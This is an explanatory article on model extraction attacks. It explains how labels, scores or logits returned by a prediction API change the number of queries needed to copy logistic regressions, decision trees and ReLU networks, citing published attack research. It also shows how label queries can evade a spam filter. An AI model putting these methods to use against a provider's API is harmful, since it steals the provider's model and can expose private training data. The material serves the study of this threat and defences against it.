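# How the detail of a model's outputs changes the cost of extracting it

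## What an API can return and how extraction cost is counted

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and recording its answers. The model runs on a provider's server, and users reach it through an API (application programming interface), usually for a fee. They never see its weights, the numbers set during training. An extractor uses the pairs of inputs and answers either to calculate the weights or to train a second model that answers in the same way. The model behind the API is the target model, and the extractor's version is the copy.

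In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) extracted models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services. They list three motives for extraction: to stop paying for queries, to prepare to evade a spam or fraud filter, or to learn something about private training data. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, to cover copying a model's general abilities, copying one chosen ability, and recovering parameters or architecture.

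How many queries any of this takes depends heavily on how much each answer contains.

### From a bare label to raw logits

Take a classifier that sorts animal photographs into three classes. For one photograph it computes a raw score for each class: 3.2 for fox, 1.7 for dog and −0.4 for cat. These raw scores are logits. They can be any real numbers, and they need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

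pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all classes. Here the three exponentials are about 24.53, 5.47 and 0.67, and dividing each by their total of 30.68 gives 0.800, 0.178 and 0.022. A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of such a number. Language models do the same calculation with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of classes, and with a vocabulary of many thousands in place of three.

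Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sort API answers into five levels. For the fox photograph they look like this:

| Kind of answer | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Hard label (top-1 label) | fox |
| Label with one score | fox 0.800 |
| Top-k scores, with k = 2 | fox 0.800, dog 0.178 |
| All probabilities | fox 0.800, dog 0.178, cat 0.022 |
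| (the same as log-probabilities) | fox −0.224, dog −1.724, cat −3.824 |
| Raw logits | fox 3.2, dog 1.7, cat −0.4 |

A user can compute any row of the table from the rows below it. Someone who receives probabilities can therefore ignore them and use an extraction method designed for labels, so more detail never raises the minimum cost of extraction. How much it lowers that cost can depend on the number of possible outputs. With three classes, the top two probabilities determine the third because all three sum to one, but with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the top two don't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens.

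Tramèr and colleagues found that in 2016, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision scores along with the label. But providers usually do not show users raw logits, as Ito, Miura and Todo note in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026).

### What each answer leaves open

Add 5 to every logit in the example, so that they become 8.2, 6.7 and 4.6. The probabilities do not move. Adding any constant s multiplies each exponential by exp(s), and the factor cancels:

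exp(zᵢ + s) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + s) = exp(s)·exp(zᵢ) / (exp(s)·Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pᵢ

Probabilities therefore determine the logits only up to a constant shift, but they do give the exact differences between logits. The logarithm of pᵢ is zᵢ minus a term that all classes share, so subtracting one log-probability from another cancels that term. For example, the log-probabilities −0.224 and −1.724 differ by 1.5, as do the corresponding logits, 3.2 and 1.7.

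The shift can differ from input to input, so probabilities don't fully determine the weights. In a softmax classifier (also called multiclass logistic regression), each class has one weight per input feature and a constant, the bias. Its logit is the weighted sum of the features plus the bias. Adding the same list of numbers to every class's weights, and the same number to every bias, shifts all logits for a given input equally and leaves every probability unchanged. With 64 features and 10 classes, the classifier has 10 × 65 = 650 parameters. Probabilities can't identify one common set of 65, which leaves 585 that they can.

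The overall scale of the logits also cannot be recovered from hard labels, however many are collected. Ito and colleagues point out that multiplying all logits by the same positive number preserves every label. Logits of 32, 17 and −4 still give the photograph the label "fox", although the probability of "fox" has gone from 0.800 to more than 0.999999.

A hard label also differs from a sampled token, though both look like a single word without a probability. The hard label is always the top class, so repeating a query about the same photograph gives no new information. A language model normally draws its next token at random from its probabilities. If "fox" has probability 0.8, it appears in about 800 of 1,000 draws, so the frequencies give an estimate of the probabilities that the API doesn't return.

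### Queries, tokens, money

Extraction is usually measured by its query cost, the number of requests it needs. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) treat the extractor as a learner who may choose any input and pays a fixed price for each answer. That fits a classifier whose provider charges per prediction. In 2016, Amazon charged 10 cents per thousand predictions, Google charged at least 50 cents, and BigML charged between 10 cents and $5.

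*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, notes that one request for an explanation can make the server run the target model many times. It recommends that researchers state whether they are counting requests or model runs. Requests are the relevant count for comparing bills, but the information released may depend on the number of model runs instead.

Language-model APIs mostly charge by the token, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the bill. Token cost is the number of tokens sent and received. Ten thousand requests, each with a 50-token prompt and a one-token reply, use 510,000 tokens. With 1,000-token replies, they use 10.5 million, though the query cost is the same. The price is the token count multiplied by the provider's rate, which often differs for input and output tokens.

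Query time can matter too. Tramèr and colleagues measured about 100 milliseconds per query on Amazon and 500 on BigML. An extractor whose inputs don't depend on earlier answers can submit them all in one batch, while one who chooses each input based on the last answer has to wait for each response.

### What counts as a successful copy

An extraction cost is meaningful only alongside the quality of the resulting copy. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals for extraction. Task accuracy is the share of inputs for which the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share for which it gives the same answer as the target model, whether or not that answer is correct. Functional equivalence means that the copy matches the target on every possible input, though its weights may differ in ways that don't affect any output.

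Accuracy and fidelity differ whenever the target model makes mistakes. Suppose it mislabels one photograph in ten. A copy with perfect fidelity repeats those mistakes and is 90% accurate, while a copy that is always right has a fidelity of only 90%. Someone who wants a free classifier would prefer the second copy, but someone who wants to rehearse an attack on the target model needs the first.

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to test it. Tramèr and colleagues measure it both on held-out data that resemble the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, because a copy can do well on one and badly on the other. Researchers accept a tolerance for functional equivalence because they can't test every input and computers round numbers. *Navigating the Deep* (2025), which studies networks that return their full 64-bit output, calls a copy equivalent when its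 relative error stays below a chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

This makes it hard to compare figures from different papers. For that reason, *SoK* does not rank extraction methods across papers. It recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries, or comparing query counts at a fixed level of fidelity.

### A floor under the number of queries

Some of the effect of output detail follows from counting alone. If each answer can take c different values, an extractor that makes q queries can see at most c^q different sequences of answers. This limit holds even if the extractor chooses each input based on earlier answers, because those answers already determine the next input. An extractor that gets the same sequence of answers from two different target models must produce the same copy for both, so q answers can tell apart at most c^q models.

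An answer with c possible values carries at most log₂(c) bits. For example, a label from 10 classes carries at most log₂(10), or about 3.32 bits. Identifying one model out of 2^N takes N bits, so it requires at least N / log₂(c) queries.

For the classifier with 64 inputs and 10 classes, the 585 parameters that probabilities can identify come to 9,360 bits if the extractor wants each to 16 bits. Dividing by 3.32 gives a floor of 2,818 label queries. An answer with all ten probabilities contains nine independent numbers, since the tenth follows from the sum. At 16 bits each that is 144 bits, and 9,360 / 144 is exactly 65. The levels in between fall where one would expect:

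| Answer, with scores of 16 bits | Most bits per answer | Fewest queries |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 3.3 | 2,818 |
| Label with one score | 19.3 | 485 |
| Top-3 scores | 57.5 | 163 |
| All probabilities | 144 | 65 |

Extraction from raw logits also takes at least 65 queries, because each answer contains a tenth number but the extractor must also recover the 65 parameters that the softmax hides. Labels don't reveal the overall scale, so a label-only extractor can recover at most 584 parameters, which lowers the minimum number of label queries slightly, to 2,813.

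The choice of 16 bits per parameter affects the minimum number of queries for labels but hardly changes it for probabilities. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues, treats the weights as a secret key with 64 bits per parameter, the precision at which its target models compute. At 64 bits, the 585 parameters hold 37,440 bits, and the minimum for labels rises to 11,271 queries. The minimum for probabilities is still 65 if they are also returned at 64 bits, because each number in the answer then has as much precision as each unknown weight requires. A label still provides only a few bits, so the extra precision takes more queries.

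A similar rule applies to random answers, such as sampled tokens. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) replaces log₂(c) with I, the average number of bits that one answer reveals about the hidden quantity. To pick out one of K equally likely candidates with a failure probability of at most ε, an extractor needs at least ((1 − ε)·log₂(K) − 1) / I queries. With I at its maximum of 3.32 bits, tolerating a 1% risk of failure lowers the bound only from 2,818 queries to 2,790.

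The bound gives a minimum extraction cost and does not predict what any real method will need. An answer carries the maximum information only when all its possible values are equally likely to the extractor, and most answers are easier to guess than that. A label that the extractor could already predict with 99% confidence provides about a tenth of a bit. Informative labels come from inputs near a decision boundary, where the top class changes, and finding those inputs takes additional queries.

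Extraction can reach the minimum number of queries when a classifier has a single boundary on a line. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns "no" below a threshold and "yes" above it. Locating the threshold to one part in a thousand takes on the order of a thousand randomly drawn points. A binary search, which halves the interval with each query, needs ten, which is the minimum because log₂(1,000) is just under ten.

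At the other extreme, Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that can take far more queries to extract than the bit count suggests. One network, nine units wide, reads three pixels with 256 possible values each. It returns zero everywhere except inside one small box out of 256³, or about 16.8 million. The box's position is only 24 bits of information, which would fit in a single 64-bit logit. But a query that misses returns zero and rules out only one box, so finding the right one takes about 16.8 million queries in the worst case, even with raw logits.

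Ordinary trained classifiers are much easier to extract than that. For one with 64 inputs and 10 classes, Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries with probabilities, about 10 times the floor, and 65,000 with labels alone, about 23 times the floor for labels.

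## Logistic regression and decision trees: scores compared with labels

The 650-query extraction works because every probability the API returns gives the extractor an equation in the target model's unknown weights. With enough equations, the extractor can solve for the weights. A label gives only an inequality, because it shows only that one class had a higher logit than the others. The extractor needs many inequalities to narrow a weight down to the value that a single equation would determine.

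### Solving for the weights

Binary logistic regression decides between two classes, such as spam and not spam. It multiplies each of the d input features by a weight, sums the products and adds a bias b. The result is the logit t = w·x + b, which the sigmoid function turns into the probability of the positive class:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

This is the softmax for two classes when the other class has a logit of zero. The sigmoid never gives the same output for two different logits, so the extractor can reverse it:

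ln(p / (1 − p)) = t = w·x + b

The extractor chooses x and receives p, so only w and b are unknown. They contain d + 1 numbers in total, and the equation is linear in them. So d + 1 queries are enough if the input vectors, each with a 1 appended for the bias, are linearly independent. Inputs drawn at random from a continuous range almost always meet this condition. With fewer queries, infinitely many sets of weights fit the answers.

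Take a target model with two features, weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0.5. Three queries are enough:

| Input | Score returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The query at (0, 0) gives the bias directly. Subtracting it from the other two equations gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. Exact scores give exact weights, and even the four-decimal scores in the table give w₁ = 1.999, w₂ = −1.000 and a bias of 0.500.

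Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions trained on six two-class data sets, with between 2 and 112 features. Extraction took 41 queries on average and at most 113. Every copy gave the same label as its target on all the held-out data and on 10,000 random inputs, and its probabilities differed from the target's by less than one part in a billion. The extractor can send all the inputs in one batch, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set. A model with 108 features takes 109 queries, even if it was trained on tens of thousands of census records.

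### More classes, and a hidden layer

For a softmax classifier with c classes (softmax regression), let wᵢ and bᵢ be the weights and bias of class i. The probabilities themselves are not linear in the weights, but the logarithm of the ratio between any two of them is:

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

If the extractor picks one class as a reference and compares the others with it, each answer gives c − 1 linear equations. Again, d + 1 independent queries are enough, here to recover all the differences between the classes' parameters, which are all that can be learned from the probabilities. For the handwritten-digit classifier with 64 features and 10 classes, that is 65 queries, which equals the lower bound from counting.

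Tramèr and colleagues used ten times as many queries because they didn't take logarithms of ratios. Instead, they used a standard optimiser to adjust a copy's weights until its probabilities matched the returned ones, allowing one query per parameter. This took 260 queries on average over seven data sets and 650 for the digits. All the copies matched their targets on every tested input. A careful extractor with high-precision scores could use far fewer queries than this convenient method.

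Unlike taking logarithms, fitting also works on one-vs-rest models, which train a separate binary regression for each class and rescale the scores to sum to one. Each logit goes through its own sigmoid before the rescaling, so the log-ratios are no longer linear. On a one-vs-rest model with 530 parameters, the extracted copy agreed with the original on 99.98% of test data after 265 queries and on 100% after 530.

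A hidden layer makes the equations harder to solve. In a network with one hidden layer, each of h hidden units computes a weighted sum of the features and applies a non-linear function to it, such as the hyperbolic tangent. The softmax layer takes the outputs of these units as its input. The log-ratios are linear in those outputs but not in the hidden units' own weights, because taking logarithms doesn't undo the non-linear function.

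The extractor can still fit a copy by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. For softmax regression, the mismatch (with a small penalty on large weights) is a convex function with a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches. For the network, the mismatch isn't convex. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so both settings fit perfectly. Halfway between these settings, the two units are identical and the network generally no longer fits, whereas a convex function can't rise between two of its minima. Gradient descent can therefore stop at a local minimum, where no small change reduces the mismatch but the copy is still wrong.

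More queries reduced the problem in the experiments. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters on census data, and extracted it with four different budgets:

| Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Across all the multiclass data sets, extracting such networks took an average of 5,410 queries for more than 99.9% agreement, and 54,100 for agreement on every tested input. Researchers have since found ways to extract deeper networks of a particular type exactly, without this kind of fitting.

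Equation solving also depends on knowing the form of the equations. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a softmax regression by fitting a network with 1,000 hidden units. This took 5,300 queries, compared with 530 when they fitted another softmax regression, and produced a worse copy, with 99.5% agreement. An extractor who isn't sure of the model type can collect one set of answers, fit several types to it and keep whichever best predicts a separate set.

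### When the solution contains training data

In some models, the unknowns include training examples. Kernel logistic regression classifies an input by measuring its similarity to a stored selection of training examples. Tramèr and colleagues trained such a model on handwritten digits, with 20 stored images, and solved 50,000 equations for 1,490 unknowns. Each query returned ten scores, one per equation, so this took 5,000 queries. The solution contained recognisable versions of the stored images. A second model stored all 1,257 training images, but the copy could store only ten. The recovered images looked like averages of the training digits in each class.

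An extracted model can also reduce the number of queries that other attacks need. Researchers had earlier reconstructed a recognisable face from a face-recognition model's training set with about 20,600 queries, so reconstructing the faces of all 40 people in the set would have taken around 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues first extracted the model with 41,216 queries, then ran the reconstruction on their own copy without querying the original again. The faces were visually indistinguishable from those reconstructed with the original model.

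### The same two weights from labels alone

Now suppose the API for the two-feature model returns only "positive" or "negative". The answer is positive when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero. The three earlier queries return positive, positive and negative, and countless other models would return the same labels.

The extractor can search for the boundary instead. With x₂ held at 0, the label is negative at x₁ = −1 and positive at x₁ = 1, so the boundary lies between them. The label at the midpoint, 0, is positive, which leaves the interval from −1 to 0. The label at the next midpoint, −0.5, is negative, which leaves −0.5 to 0. Eleven such queries shrink the interval around the boundary at −0.25 from a width of 2 to 2/2¹¹, just under 0.001. Another 11 queries along the other axis, with x₁ held at 0, find the boundary at x₂ = 0.5. Checking the labels at the ends of the two starting intervals adds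 up to four more queries.

Both points lie on the boundary, where the logit is zero:

−0.25·w₁ + b = 0, so w₁ = 4b

0.5·w₂ + b = 0, so w₂ = −2b

The positive label at (0, 0) shows that b is positive, but its size is unknown, because labels don't depend on the overall scale of the weights and bias. Weights of (4, −2) with a bias of 1 would fit just as well.

So two dozen label queries recover less than three scores do, and each further decimal place costs about 3.3 more label queries per axis.

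### The Lowd-Meek line search

Searching along the axes fails if the boundary crosses an axis far outside the range searched, or never crosses it. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) avoids this problem with a method that starts from one positive and one negative input and works for any linear classifier with continuous features.

1. Change the features of the positive input, one at a time, to their values in the negative input until the label flips. The feature that flipped it has a non-zero weight, and the direction of the change gives its sign. This takes at most one query per feature.
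2. Set that weight to 1 or −1, according to its sign. This chooses a scale for all the weights.
3. Bisect on the same feature to find a negative input right next to the boundary. Then move that input one unit further into the negative side, where its logit, on the chosen scale, is almost exactly −1.
4. For each remaining feature, find the change that brings the input back to the boundary. If the change is s, the weight is 1/s. The search takes ever larger steps until the label flips, and then bisects.

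In the example, let x₁ be the feature whose weight is set to 1. With x₂ = 0, the boundary is at x₁ = −0.25, so the point one unit past it is (−1.25, 0). From there, the label flips back when x₂ reaches −2, which gives w₂ = 1/(−2) = −0.5. The weights (1, −0.5) are half the true weights.

If very large steps in both directions don't flip the label, the method treats the weight as zero. The number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of the required precision and of the ratio between the weights. But the method assumes that the extractor can set a feature to any real number. An API that accepts only values between −1 and 1 would reject the point (−1.25, 0), and the extractor would have to take a smaller step.

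Lowd and Meek studied how easily a spammer could find a message that gets through a filter with as few changes as possible, rather than how to copy the filter. Many spam filters have only yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, and line searches are impossible on those. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether such a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. Recovering a filter's weights from labels can therefore be intractable, but evading the filter with labels alone was much easier. On filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, a spammer who could add or remove 1,000 common words typically needed 10,000 to 25,000 queries, depending on the type of filter. The resulting message typically had about 11% more changes than the minimum. These figures exclude runs in which the search never found a first word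 that mattered.

### Retraining on labels

A more general approach is to collect labelled inputs and train a copy on them. Tramèr and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the inputs: at random, by line searches towards the target's decision boundaries, and by adaptive retraining. Adaptive retraining divides the query budget into rounds. In the first round, the extractor sends random inputs to the API and trains a copy on the labels it returns. In each later round, the extractor sends points close to the copy's decision boundary, where the copy is least certain, then adds the newly labelled points to the training set and retrains the copy.

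For binary logistic regression, adaptive retraining worked best with small query budgets, producing copies with more than 99% agreement after 827 queries on average. The Lowd-Meek search overtook it once the budget allowed a line search for every feature, which took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. The line search doesn't apply to more than two classes. It also fails if the service converts categories such as "colour" into numerical features itself, because the extractor then can't search along those features. Adaptive retraining performed about as well in that situation as with direct access to the features.

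Adaptive retraining was also the best of the three for softmax models. Line searches there did no better than random inputs, possibly because the extractor had to spread them over several boundaries. For networks, neither strategy gave much improvement over random inputs. The averages at the two output levels are as follows:

| Target model | Queries with scores | Agreement | Queries with labels | Agreement |
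|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary logistic regression | 41 | 100% | 827 (adaptive retraining) | over 99% |
| Softmax regression | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Softmax regression, digits only | 650 | 100% | 65,000 | over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.16% |

The network is the only case where twenty times the queries still left a clearly worse copy. On random inputs, its agreement was only 98.24%. (The paper prints both of these label-only figures as error rates, but its discussion makes sense only if they are agreement rates.)

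The ratios in the table are approximate because Tramèr and colleagues set their query budgets as multiples of the number of parameters. The 26,000 queries for softmax models are 100 per parameter, and the 2,050 for the Lowd-Meek search are 50 per parameter. These budgets worked, but a better algorithm could need fewer queries.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted linear classifiers from labels using a method from active learning, which studies how to choose the examples to label. The method tracks the set of weight vectors that fit all the labels received so far, and picks each new input to shrink that set quickly. This amounts to bisection in many dimensions at once. It takes about 2d·log(1/ε) queries to get within a distance ε of the true weights, with both vectors scaled to length one. On a two-class digits problem with 64 features, it reached a distance of 0.0001 with 900 label queries.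 A counting argument gives a minimum of about 840 queries at this precision, so there is little room for improvement. The Lowd-Meek search took 1,879 queries on the same data and ended at a distance of 0.665, although it wasn't designed to minimise that distance.

An attacker who saw the scores could recover these 64 weights in 64 queries. Withholding the scores of a linear classifier therefore multiplies the number of queries by about 14 at this precision, not 50. At Amazon's price, extraction from labels alone costs nine cents.

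Chandrasekaran and colleagues also improved on adaptive retraining for support vector machines. These draw a boundary between two classes and return no probabilities, so the extractor has only labels to work with. A radial kernel allows the boundary to curve. Tramèr and colleagues had extracted support vector machines with radial kernels with over 99% accuracy, using 2,050 queries on average. The newer method generates random candidate inputs, uses the current copy to find the one nearest the copy's boundary, and queries only that one. On census data it took 48 queries, compared with 10,901 for adaptive retraining, and the copy was slightly more accurate. On the three other data sets it used 80% to 92% fewer queries, but accuracy fell by three to four percentage points.

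### Decision trees: the score as an identifier

A decision tree tests an input against a series of conditions, such as whether an applicant's income is above a threshold. The results lead to a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. The score reflects how well that label fitted the training examples that reached the leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score, so no formula connects the score to the input, and equation solving doesn't work.

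The label and score together also usually identify the leaf an input reached, and so the path that leads to it. Two leaves often have the same label, but they seldom also have the same score to five decimal places. If one applicant gets "good risk, 0.91237" and another gets "good risk, 0.87411", they reached different leaves. An API that returned only labels would return "good risk" for both.

Tramèr and colleagues' path-finding method uses the leaf identifier returned by each query. Their example is a tree that splits on colour and on size, which ranges from 0 to 100. Suppose a red object of size 50 reaches leaf 2. The extractor keeps the colour fixed and queries sizes 0 and 100, which return leaves 1 and 5. The path to leaf 2 therefore depends on size, and bisection shows that the identifier changes at 40 and 60. Trying the other colours at size 50 shows which of them also lead to leaf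 2. The extractor now knows the conditions for reaching leaf 2 and has inputs that reach other leaves. Repeating the procedure from each new leaf eventually maps the whole tree.

If all the features are yes-or-no questions, the number of queries needed with leaf identifiers grows with the number of leaves times the number of features. For the best label-only algorithm that Tramèr and colleagues knew of, the number of queries depends on 2 to the power of the tree's depth. In a very lopsided tree, the depth can be almost as large as the number of leaves, so identifiers can reduce the number of queries exponentially compared with that algorithm.

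A faster version uses incomplete inputs, which several services accepted in 2016. When BigML's trees reached a question about a missing feature, they stopped and returned the label and score stored at that point. The extractor sends an empty input to get the identifier of the tree's first question, then fills in one feature at a time. Only the feature that the question is about changes the answer. The extractor then repeats this for each question down the tree.

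Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions on eight trees that BigML's users had made public. They ran the trees on their own computer and used only the information that the online service would have returned. The last two trees in the table predict a number instead of a class:

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries, complete inputs (test agreement) | Queries, incomplete inputs (test agreement) |
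|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 (100%) | 29,609 (100%) |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 (92.45%) | 4,013 (100%) |
| Happiness survey | 159 | 113 | 7,434 (99.98%) | 2,752 (100%) |
| Email importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 (99.13%) | 4,081 (99.81%) |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 (87.20%) | 21,808 (99.70%) |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 (100%) | 1,150 (100%) |
| Medical charges | 49 | 49 | 5,966 (100%) | 1,788 (100%) |
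| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 (100%) | 7,390 (100%) |

Both versions recovered the tree perfectly when every leaf had its own identifier. Shared identifiers cause errors because the extractor misses a split if the leaves on both sides of it have the same identifier. The steak tree had only 28 identifiers for 193 leaves, and the version that used complete inputs never reached most of the leaves, so it used fewer queries than the other version and produced a poor copy.

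Tramèr and colleagues didn't try to extract trees from labels alone, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues did. Their method goes through random inputs and is more likely to query one when two trees that disagree about it fit the earlier answers almost equally well. It took 244,188 queries on census data and 254,892 on the happiness survey, 13 to 14 times as many as path-finding, which took 18,323 and 18,907. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured how often each tree was correct, and their extracted trees were not necessarily exact copies. On the steak survey, the extracted tree was right 73.1% of the time and the target only 52.1%, so the two must disagree on at least 21% of the inputs. The comparison therefore shows how many queries it takes to get an equally useful tree from labels, but not how many an exact copy would take.

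Some APIs also expose a tree by explaining each decision with a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would have altered the result. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, showed how to use these explanations to copy a tree exactly. The extractor queries the centre of the input space, say (0.5, 0.5), and learns that the nearest input with a different label is (0.5, 0.4). The tree must have a split at 0.4 on the second feature, so the extractor cuts the space there and repeats the procedure in each part. A part with no counterfactual has the same label throughout and needs no further queries.

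In experiments, this method took orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. It also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, so a score doesn't identify a single leaf. However, the API must return the closest possible counterfactual and let the extractor restrict the search to a chosen part of the input space. The server must also solve an optimisation problem for each answer.

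### The commercial services of 2016

Tramèr and colleagues used the same methods on the live services of BigML and Amazon. On BigML, they trained the German credit tree, offered it for paid use and extracted it from a second account. They recovered every path exactly, using either 1,722 complete inputs or 1,150 incomplete ones. The extraction with incomplete inputs took 631 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the server.

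Amazon used logistic regression, but by default it first sorted the values of each numerical feature into bins that held equal numbers of training examples, and gave each bin its own weight. The extractor had to find the bin edges before solving any equations. It could find them from the returned score, which stayed the same while a feature moved within a bin and changed when the feature crossed an edge. Amazon also accepted incomplete inputs and treated missing features as zero, so a query with only one feature filled in gave an equation with one unknown weight.

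Extracting a census model this way took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost 15 cents. Extracting the digits model, with binning switched off, took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. All the copies agreed with their targets on every tested input. Amazon's documentation didn't describe all of these transformations, so Tramèr and colleagues guessed the missing details and kept the guesses that led to a working copy.

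They reported their findings to the companies in February 2016. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues reviewed the services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft a few years later, all three still returned confidence scores for regression models. But most providers did not readily offer predictions for incomplete inputs, which had made trees so easy to extract.

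## Recovering a neural network's weights from exact outputs

An extractor can also recover the weights of a network with hidden layers directly, without fitting a copy by gradient descent. This works if the hidden units use the ReLU function and the API returns the network's numerical outputs in full. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a hidden unit contributes a linear function of its inputs when its weighted sum plus bias is positive (the unit is on) and nothing otherwise (the unit is off). The network's output changes linearly with its input as long as no unit switches on or off. The slope changes only at critical points, the inputs at which a unit switches, and the size of the change depends on that unit's weights.

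### One bend in one dimension

For example, the network f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 1 has one input and one hidden unit. An extractor who sees only its outputs gets f(0) = 1, f(0.5) = 1 and f(1) = 4. If f were a straight line, f(0.5) would be 2.5, so f bends somewhere between 0 and 1.

Bisection would find the bend's position one binary digit at a time. Jagielski and colleagues use a faster method, which measures the slope at each end of the interval and extends the two lines until they meet. Here f(0.01) = 1, so the left line is flat at y = 1. At the right end, f(0.99) = 3.94, which gives a slope of 0.06/0.01 = 6 and the line y = 6x − 2. The lines meet at x = 0.5, y = 1. The real output at x = 0.5 is also 1, which confirms that the interval contains a single bend. If there were several bends, the real output would almost always differ from the predicted one, and the extractor would split the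 interval and try again. Once a single bend is isolated, the method finds its position to more than 20 binary digits with a small, fixed number of queries.

At the bend, the slope changes by 6, the product of the unit's incoming weight of 2 and its outgoing weight of 3. No set of outputs is enough to determine each weight separately, because 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 1 and 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 1 are the same function. The extractor can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, as long as it divides the outgoing weights by the same number.

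The bend also doesn't determine the sign of the unit's input weight and bias. The same function can be written as 3·ReLU(1 − 2x) + 6x − 2, where the unit is on to the left of 0.5 rather than the right. This network has no other unit that could produce the 6x term, so the flat left side shows that the unit is off there. In a larger network, other units could produce that term, so the extractor has to find the sign in a separate step.

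### Reading a unit's weights

When a network has many inputs, the critical points of a first-layer unit form a flat boundary, w·x + b = 0, where w lists the unit's incoming weights and b is its bias. The extractor picks a random line through the input space and searches along it for bends in the network's output. If the network has only one hidden layer, a long enough line crosses every unit's boundary exactly once.

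At a critical point x\*, the extractor takes a small step ε in some direction Δ, takes the same step backwards, and computes the finite difference

f(x\* + εΔ) + f(x\* − εΔ) − 2f(x\*)

Units that don't switch contribute equal and opposite changes, which cancel. The switching unit's sum is ε(w·Δ) on one side and −ε(w·Δ) on the other, and ReLU keeps only the positive one. The finite difference is therefore εv|w·Δ|, where v is the unit's outgoing weight.

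Suppose w = (2, −4, 1) and v = 3. Steps along each of the three inputs give 6, 12 and 3 after dividing by ε, so the weights have sizes in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0.5. A step along the first two inputs together gives 3·|2 − 4| = 6. It would have given 6 + 12 = 18 if those weights had the same sign, so their signs differ. A step along the first and third inputs together gives 6 + 3 = 9, so those signs agree. The weights are (1, −2, 0.5) or (−1, 2, −0.5), up to a positive scale, and the bias follows from w·x\* + b = 0.

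Each finite difference takes two new queries. A unit with d inputs needs d finite differences for the sizes of its weights and d − 1 for their relative signs, or about 3,100 queries per unit for a 784-pixel image. The total therefore grows with the number of weights. Once the extractor knows the whole hidden layer, including the signs, it can compute the hidden units' outputs. The network's output is linear in these, so the extractor can find the outgoing weights by solving linear equations.

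### Removing a layer and starting again

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended this to deeper networks by recovering one layer at a time. Once the attacker knows a layer completely, they can calculate its outputs for any input and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network that takes those outputs as its input.

A line through a deep network's input space crosses the boundaries of units in every layer, and a bend in the output doesn't show which layer it came from. Carlini and colleagues treat every critical point as if it came from the layer they are working on, then keep the calculated weights that repeat. Two critical points of the same unit in that layer give the same weights up to scale. For a unit in a later layer, the calculated weights depend on which units in between are on, so two of its critical points rarely give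 matching weights.

Beyond the first layer, the extractor can't change a unit's inputs one at a time, because they are outputs of the previous layer. Instead, it changes the network's input in random directions, calculates how each change affects the previous layer's outputs, and solves a system of linear equations for the unit's weights. At any given critical point, about half of the previous layer's units are typically off and output zero, so the weights on their connections can't be recovered there. Different weights are missing at other critical points of the same unit, and the extractor joins the partial solutions by matching the weights they share.

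### Finding the signs

At this stage the extractor knows each unit's boundary but not on which side the unit is active. If a layer has no more units than the network has inputs, and the extractor can freely control the layer's inputs, it can calculate an input change that alters one unit's sum without altering any other's. It then applies this change in both directions from that unit's critical point. The output changes in the direction that switches the unit on and stays exactly the same in the other.

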